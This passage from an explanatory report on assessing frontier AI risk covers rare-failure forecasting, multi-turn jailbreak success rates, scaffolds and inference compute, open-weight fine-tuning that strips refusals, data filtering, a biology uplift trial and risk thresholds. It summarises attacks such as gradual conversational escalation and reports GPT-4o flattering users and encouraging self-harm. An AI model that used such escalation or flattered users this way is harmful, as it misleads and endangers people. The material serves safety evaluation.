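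The method matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattering the user and making things up, which don't require a harmful request. It could still miss a danger if the original model can be harmful in a way that the unsafe copy rarely is, because most samples would then contain no examples of it and the estimate would usually be too low.

Because the estimates took less computation, the researchers could also test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with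 the worst of the 25 rewordings. The first figure is too low to confirm with 10,000 samples, but the second is high enough to check easily. An assessor who measures the risk precisely for one wording may therefore still know little about the risk from the question.

Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. If a share s of queries exceeds a danger threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s at 0.1% and 2,000 new queries, this is about 86%. The predictions were accurate, but rewordings of the same question probably ended up in both groups, so the new queries were similar to those used to make the predictions. The researchers also filled a gap in the earlier forecasts by estimating the chance of any harmful answer rather than of one fixed sentence.

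The method requires access to the model's parameters, which a company may not want to give a regulator or private auditor. The experiments also covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering, whereas many current models do.

### Different users and undefined behaviours

Both methods assume that the test queries resemble what users will send. That assumption is plausible for a model that replaces a similar one, because the developer can draw test queries from past use or run a small public trial. It is less plausible when a new ability attracts new users, who may ask for things that nobody asked of the old model.

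Attackers are a harder problem because they adapt. In the main experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI model wrote all the queries without seeing how the tested model responded. A real attacker reads the refusal and tries something else. They may also post a successful prompt online, and a query that was one in 100,000 may become common within days. Developers can correct a forecast by monitoring real queries after release, but some of the harm may have happened by then.

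As with fine-tuning, an assessor has to define a behaviour before testing for it. Jones and colleagues looked for particular sentences and key terms, and Angell and colleagues needed to give a judge a description of harm. A developer could accurately forecast how often its model will explain how to make a nerve agent, and learn nothing about the model's ability to run a type of fraud that nobody has thought of. These forecasts are therefore most useful for known dangers that a safeguard usually blocks, and much less useful for latent capabilities that nobody has found.

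### From single prompts to conversations

Most of these experiments treat each query separately, but people have long conversations with chatbots. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and criticises tests that use only single prompts. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's explanation that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

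Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user disguises a romance scam as a search for a well-off partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and react to the answers, and fails the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. It also counts unnecessary refusals as errors, because a model that refuses to discuss suicide at all would score well on refusals but would not help someone in crisis.

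Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations. Conley and Chang (2026) report in *Proprietary Problems* that the two kinds of test ranked the models differently. The table uses results from SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The conversations averaged about five prompts, so the last column gives the success rate for five independent attempts if each worked as often as a single prompt.

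| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Five independent attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

More attempts alone could explain much of the increase in the first four rows, assuming that an attack counts as successful if any prompt in it works. This calculation overstates the effect of repetition, because some requests are harder than others and repeated attempts at a hard one help less. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro still did clearly worse in conversation than it predicts, so gradual escalation probably contributed. Amazon's Nova Micro did far better in conversation, which suggests that the two sets of prompts differed in more than length. Switching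 on Grok's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%, so settings matter too.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) studies repeated attempts more directly by measuring how often a model responds safely at each turn. The rate of safe responses fell as conversations went on. The simulated attackers' messages did not become more unsafe or effective, so the models seem to have become less reliable. In that case, a failure rate measured on first messages is too low for later ones, and multiplying it by the number of messages still underestimates the expected number of failures in a conversation.

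Conversations are more realistic than single prompts but cost more to run and grade, so testers usually run fewer of them. Anthropic's guide to wellbeing evaluations suggests at least 100 items for complex multi-turn tests, a tenth of what it suggests for single prompts. Cisco ran about 97 conversations per model. If none of 100 conversations fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to conversations with a simulated user, which could measure rare failures with fewer conversations. They haven't tried it yet, and the estimate would depend on how closely the simulated user resembles the model's eventual users.

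## Capabilities gained after release

Testers measure a model with particular tools and a particular amount of computation. After release, users can change both without changing the model's parameters. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call the resulting improvements "non-model gains". They distinguish inference gain (from letting the model work for longer), systems gain (from connecting it to better software) and asset gain (from giving it data that the testers never had). Developers already try to anticipate these gains in their tests, but they can't foresee everything that people will build.

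### Longer and repeated attempts

Inference gain comes from spending more computation on a task. With little skill, a user can let one attempt run longer, so the model has time to find and fix its mistakes, or start several attempts and keep the best. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the operator needed no particular technical knowledge.

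Drawing more capability out of a released model doesn't take much money. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests from March 2026, run with the security firm Irregular, in which recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

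Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points but requires as many additional tokens as were already used. The gains may shrink further at the largest budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that all four kept improving, but each further tenfold increase eventually produced a smaller gain. At that point, starting a new attempt was a better use of tokens than extending the old one.

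A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it can make a model look capable of only short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, but extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

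Outside cybersecurity, the gains vary a lot. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with larger inference compute budgets than evaluators normally use. The table shows the average gain in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where the gain is in the test's own points. Where usual budgets differ, the table uses the highest of them.

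| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

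The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and gains on that test and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The software tests already had large budgets, which partly explains why models gained little on them. However, HealthBench started with a tiny budget, and increasing it about 600-fold hardly improved results.

AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. If so, testers need to worry more about inference gain in hacking, where an attacker learns within seconds whether an attack has worked and can try again, than in laboratory work, where someone following a model's advice may wait days to find out. The study also gave a model credit if any one of its submissions was correct, so a user who can't recognise the correct answer would benefit less from extra computation.

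This gain can grow without any new invention. AISI notes that the price per token falls over time, so an ability that costs too much to use when a model is released may be affordable later. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so tests with a fixed token budget understate the abilities of each generation by more than those of the last.

### Better software and restricted data

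Systems gain comes from the scaffolds, tools and elaborate prompts that people build around a model, or from fine-tuning it for a narrow job. A few products built on language models do things that would surprise the model's developer, though most don't. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Big Sleep, in which Google DeepMind connected a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It became the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Google DeepMind develops models itself, but many outside groups have since built systems that look for vulnerabilities automatically. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it for espionage.

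Designing a good scaffold takes expertise. Once someone publishes the design, though, anyone with access to the model can copy it with almost no expertise, including people less skilled than the developer's red team.

Asset gain requires something that the developer and its testers can't get, such as classified data on pathogens, a government's collection of undisclosed software flaws or specialised military hardware. Few people hold such assets, so governments are more likely than lone criminals to achieve this gain. It is very hard to measure, but Goemans and colleagues argue that it could be large because specialised datasets have improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. However, those datasets contained ordinary material, such as carefully cleaned science texts, so the comparison is weak evidence of what secret data would add.

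Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, but they then stay fixed while people use it. Continual learning may change this by letting a model update its parameters during use. Today's language models mostly don't learn this way, partly because learning a new task tends to make them worse at old ones. If researchers solve that problem, a model could drift from the version testers examined, either because a malicious user feeds it bad data or because it gradually loses its safety training.

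Developers already update models between releases, which has a similar effect on old test results. Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, with the same product name, completed it in six of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, which no model had done before.

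### Measuring the gain in training compute

A better score on a mathematics test and a better score on a coding test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore express both in the same unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. To calculate it:

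1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat the largest GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning therefore improved results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, and it used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

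Davidson and colleagues estimated this gain for a range of enhancements, using other researchers' published results. Most of the gains were above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, though some methods needed much more compute for each answer.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, compared with before |
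|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |

These figures are rough, mostly lower bounds, and each applies only to particular tests, since a tool such as a calculator improves a model's arithmetic but not its French. They are also historical, because a test of a current reasoning model already includes the gain from step-by-step reasoning. The AISI experiments of 2026 suggest that new gains have replaced that gain, at least in cybersecurity.

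Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a year later another company publishes a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On the tasks where the scaffold helps, the model now performs like one trained with:

5 × (4 × 10^24) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is twice the amount of compute at which the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk. The model's legal classification doesn't change, because the threshold applies to compute used in training, and the scaffold required no training. Even an enhancement that required fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would bring the total to only 4.04 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

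Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", introducing protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one thought to be dangerous. In their example, a developer worried about abilities typical of models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would start taking precautions at 4 × 10^24. It is hard to choose the size of the buffer because it has to allow for enhancements nobody has invented yet. Researchers also combine enhancements, and Davidson and colleagues couldn't say how large the combined effect would be.

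### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show why this doesn't work for open-weight models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

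Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can switch off the filters around it and fine-tune it to remove refusals or add abilities. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that only one skilled team needs to make such changes, because ordinary users can download the altered version. It concludes that assessors should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it. A capability that would be acceptable behind a company's safeguards may therefore be too dangerous to release openly.

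OpenAI tried to make such a judgment before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure computing budget who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version, with web access, to do as well as possible at biology, and another to do as well as possible at hacking exercises.

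In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the training made little difference. Both versions remained below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold either, even after this training. Existing open-weight models scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

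This test is much more informative than counting how often the released version refuses. But Wallace and colleagues used small training sets, fairly simple tools and the methods available in 2025, whereas attackers can apply later methods to the same parameters. They also warn against relying on comparisons with models that are already public, because a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if each one passes for being only slightly more dangerous than the last.

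Developers can delay publishing a model's parameters, a step they can't reverse. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the developer Z.AI, report that the company gave its open-weight model GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through an online service, and published the parameters only after the safety evaluations. A staged release gives outsiders time to find latent abilities while the developer can still act on what they find, but it can't help with abilities discovered after the parameters are published.

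### How far the base model limits the gains

One objection to concern about later gains is that scaffolds and extra computation can only work with what the base model provides, so that model may still limit what is possible. The hacking result for gpt-oss supports this. When gpt-oss failed, the cause was usually a general weakness, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches, and extra practice at hacking exercises didn't fix it. Without hints, all the models in the study, including o3, failed every simulated network attack. Likewise, step-by-step prompting barely helped the smaller versions of GPT-3, and Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier.

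They reply that cheap, widely available models also matter because more people become able to do dangerous things as these models improve, even if the best models still set the limit on what anyone can do. They mention a model with only 4 billion parameters that performed on par with OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3-mini when it used a new method of combining many attempts.

Both sides seem to be right about different risks. The next base model deserves most of the attention if the concern is an attack that no existing system can carry out, but small gains to an older model can matter a great deal if the concern is how many people can repeat an attack that a few experts have already managed. The limit a base model sets on later gains is also little use to assessors who can't measure it, and they can only find out how far additions can take a model by trying them. Goemans and colleagues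 want to keep rules on models and add other kinds of governance.

### Keeping the ability out of the model

If the base model limits what later additions can achieve, developers can try to lower that limit for dangerous subjects. Refusal training can at best make a dangerous ability latent, because the model keeps the knowledge behind it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from gaining the ability at all by removing the relevant texts before training.

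The test used biology questions that are harmless themselves but related to biological weapons. A simple program searched the training documents for keywords such as "pathogen". One version of the filter removed every document with at least two of the keywords, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In another version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did much worse on the dangerous subjects and as well as before on unrelated ones.

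The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. The models resisted this well, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles broke the other safeguards in the study, but not the filtering.

The attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who can do that can probably do more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than the computing power. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. An attacker who already has the right document needs the model less, but may still need help understanding the document.

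Later work suggests that filtering can be made more effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. This is like a compute-equivalent gain in reverse. Filtering whole documents had the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of about 30, and both methods worked better as the models got larger. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also suppressed medical knowledge while training a model on filtered text. Attackers would then need over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to restore that knowledge as they would after filtering alone.

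These were small models and stand-in subjects, and filtering has also failed. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with a model whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, and found no clear difference in biology scores. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filter matter, and that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxic language.

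Data filtering also removes knowledge that doctors and biologists have good reasons to want. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead proposes confining the sensitive knowledge to certain parameters during training. The developer could then delete those parameters from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. So far, the evidence comes from small models, in which deletion removed knowledge of Spanish or some knowledge of biology.

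All these methods require the developer to know which texts lead to the dangerous ability. This is feasible for a list of pathogens but may not be for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. If Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits came from general improvements, as Anthropic says, a filter strict enough to prevent it might have to remove much of the text that makes the model useful to programmers.

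## From test results to estimates of harm

A test may show that a model can explain how to grow a virus, or that it refuses to do so 99.9% of the time. A regulator cannot estimate from either result alone how many people the model is likely to hurt. That number also depends on how many people want to cause harm, what they could do without the model and how much damage a successful attack would do. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to combine test results with this other evidence.

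### A chain of four estimates

A simple way to combine them is to multiply:

expected extra harm per year = N × s × u × H

N is the number of people who seriously attempt an attack in a year, s is the chance that each gets past the safeguards, and H is the harm done by one successful attack. The uplift, u, is how much the model raises a person's chance of success above what it would be with the other means available.

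The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 people a year try to start an outbreak, 10% of them get past the safeguards, the model adds 0.1 percentage points to their chance of success, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people:

200 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 20 deaths a year

This is an average. The model adds 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years, so in most years it would cause no deaths.

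If the uplift could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 percentage point, the estimate runs from 20 to 200 deaths. A tenfold uncertainty about uplift becomes a tenfold uncertainty about harm, however well the assessor knows the other three numbers. Usually those are uncertain too. If all four have a tenfold range and the errors are independent, the result has a range of roughly a hundredfold. (This assumes bell curves on a logarithmic scale, where four ranges of one factor of ten combine to √4 = 2 factors of ten.)

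A missed ability distorts the estimate more, because an assessor who assumes zero uplift will estimate zero deaths. In the earlier example, a model that failed the test still had an 8% chance of having the dangerous ability if elicitation was good and a 23% chance if it was weak. If the ability would cause 20 deaths a year, the expected harm is 1.6 or 4.6 deaths a year.

The four numbers can also affect each other. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says "most people don't want to do terrorism", and the article adds that those who do rarely have the biological expertise. If a model makes an attack easier, more people may try.

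### A trial in a real laboratory

Researchers can measure uplift by giving a model to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

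Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Three of these were the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

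Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

AI seemed to help more with some individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

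To use this ratio in the chain, an assessor has to know how likely people are to succeed without AI. If that chance is 0.25%, another invented number, multiplying it by 1.42 adds about 0.1 percentage points, or 21 deaths a year in the earlier example. At the upper limit of the interval the model would add 81 deaths, and at the lower limit it would prevent 13, presumably by giving bad advice. The laboratory tasks weren't an attack, so the calculation only shows how much uncertainty remains after eight weeks of careful work with 153 people.

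The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

### Why written tests gave a different answer

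On written and computer-based tasks, models from the same period helped novices much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Almost 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which also matters for s in the chain.

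But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares scores on a test of troubleshooting in virology labs. Experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. The elicitation gap therefore exists for users as well as testers, and a person who learned to use the model better might get much more out of it.

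Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests overstate the help a novice gets from a model because experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

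The trial may also understate what is possible with AI help. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. Luca Righetti, another of the trial's authors, points out in an essay for the evaluation group METR (2026) that people may be slow to learn how to use a model, and that outsiders may take months to build useful tools around it. However, participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have changed much.

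### What the trial can't settle about newer models

Participants could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last weeks of the study. The researchers switched off the filters for dangerous requests, so the filters didn't cause the weak result. But these models are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

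How much has changed depends on why the novices failed. Newer models could make a large difference if the advice was wrong, but may help only a little if the novices lacked manual skill. A later analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models frequently gave the trial's participants incorrect advice. The 2025 result is therefore less reassuring about the models of late 2026, although it does not show how much better novices would do today.

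Automation may also substitute for manual skill. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Few would-be attackers own a robotic laboratory, but some companies rent theirs out.

Repeating the trial for every new model isn't practical. It cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. Waiting months between trials may be a tolerable risk for a closed model, but not for an open-weight one. Righetti also wants researchers to begin designing trials in which the participants are teams of experts, who may do far more with the same model than novices.

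### Compared with what?

The uplift in the chain depends on what people could do without the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond existing technology, such as web search or closed models. They ask assessors to name the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk and defences, show what the model adds, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state their assumptions. They examined seven earlier studies, each of a different type of misuse, and found that only one covered all of this. The other six didn't show that open models increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

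Using the framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for cyberattacks, because attackers already had automated tools for finding software flaws and defenders could use AI too. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people without any skill produce them. In judging the risk of cyberattacks, they assumed that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Claude Mythos Preview's results make that assumption look doubtful, although that model is closed.

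Choosing the baseline is difficult. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether it should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own. If companies could also count the models they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to. A moving baseline also allows risk to build up gradually, a problem OpenAI's researchers warned of when they tested gpt-oss. If each of ten releases makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the one before, an attack is about six times as likely to succeed after the tenth release as it was before the first (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2).

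Marginal risk is still the right quantity to estimate, since a model that only repeats what is in a library adds little danger. But assessors need to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with recent models. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still didn't systematically compare models with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework covers only known risks.

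### Setting a limit on risk

An estimate of harm is useful for a decision only if someone has set a limit on acceptable harm. A risk threshold sets this limit directly, for example by capping the number of percentage points a model may add to the yearly chance of a certain attack. The capability thresholds that AI companies use are instead defined by what a model can do.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company can measure the risks from hacking and biology in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so avoid spending heavily on the smaller danger. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to accept whatever level of risk it later estimates. Companies can also still look for cheaper ways to stay below the limit. But the estimates are unreliable, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to produce a low one.

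People also disagree about where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues report that, under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, the risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable if its yearly chance is above one in 10,000. A Swiss limit for such accidents at fixed installations and in tunnels is one in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds. This seems sensible, since a test score is easier to check than a forecast of deaths. This approach also forces a company to explain why it drew the line at one level of ability rather than another. At the time, companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to a disaster, without estimating how likely that was.

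### Methods from aviation and nuclear power

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could turn a limit on harm into something it can measure. The developer, or preferably a regulator, sets a risk tolerance. The developer then chooses a risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, and a control indicator, such as how often the safeguards stop an attack. Fixing any two of these three determines the third.

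The invented chain shows how this works. Suppose the tolerance is two extra deaths a year. With 200 people trying and 1,000 deaths per attack, the safeguards and the uplift have to satisfy:

s × u ≤ 2 / (200 × 1,000) = 0.00001

If a test suggests an uplift of 0.1 percentage points, the safeguards must let no more than 1% of attackers through. If the uplift is a full percentage point, the limit is 0.1%. Campos and colleagues say that a developer that can't meet the limit should pause development until it can.

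One proposal is to connect test scores with real harm using two methods from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its possible causes. Engineers can use these trees to calculate the chance of accidents too rare to observe. If an aircraft crashes only when three independent systems all fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of a crash is one in a billion per hour, or about one crash in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

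*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies similar ideas to AI. It breaks the risk from an attack into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that each step works and the damage. The researchers estimate these numbers for attacks without AI, then ask experts how much each would change if attackers used a model with a given test score. A computer repeatedly picks a value for each from the range the experts consider plausible and multiplies the values, producing a range of possible harms rather than a single figure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this approach for cyberattacks and compares estimates by human experts with estimates by language models.

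### Too little data to set the probabilities

AI assessors have few incidents to count, unlike aircraft engineers, who can measure how often a part fails. According to Ziosi and colleagues, historical data are sparse or absent for many severe but unlikely risks, and no relevant data exist for some, such as losing control of an AI system. Attackers also adapt, so a trick that beats one safeguard may beat the next. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates, as if they failed independently like aircraft parts, would then make the risk look far too small.

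The lack of disasters so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Transformer reports that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, three years without an attack would rule out only rates above about one attack a year. The invented example has one attack every 50 years, a rate nobody could confirm or refute by waiting.

Experts have to use their judgment to get from test results to estimates of harm, and Ziosi and colleagues say that researchers have barely studied how well this works for advanced AI. In the laboratory trial, for example, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were too high, and AI didn't provide the large benefit they expected.

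Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a single number can suggest false precision, especially when people use it to compare very different risks. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to quantify. These are good reasons not to approve a model just because its calculated risk is below a limit, but weaker reasons not to calculate the risk. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the number down, and outsiders can dispute an assumption only if they can see it.

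A calculation also shows which evidence would help. In the example where all four numbers had a tenfold range, measuring uplift perfectly would narrow the range of the result only from a hundredfold to about 54-fold. The assessor would still need to know how many people will try, how many will get past the safeguards and how much harm they will do, and no test of the model can establish all of that.

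## How companies decide when tests are inconclusive

A company with a finished model has to release it, restrict it or hold it back, even if nobody can say how much harm it would do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make this decision under written policies called safety frameworks. A framework lists a few dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold. The companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but some laws now require them.

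### From thresholds to safeguards

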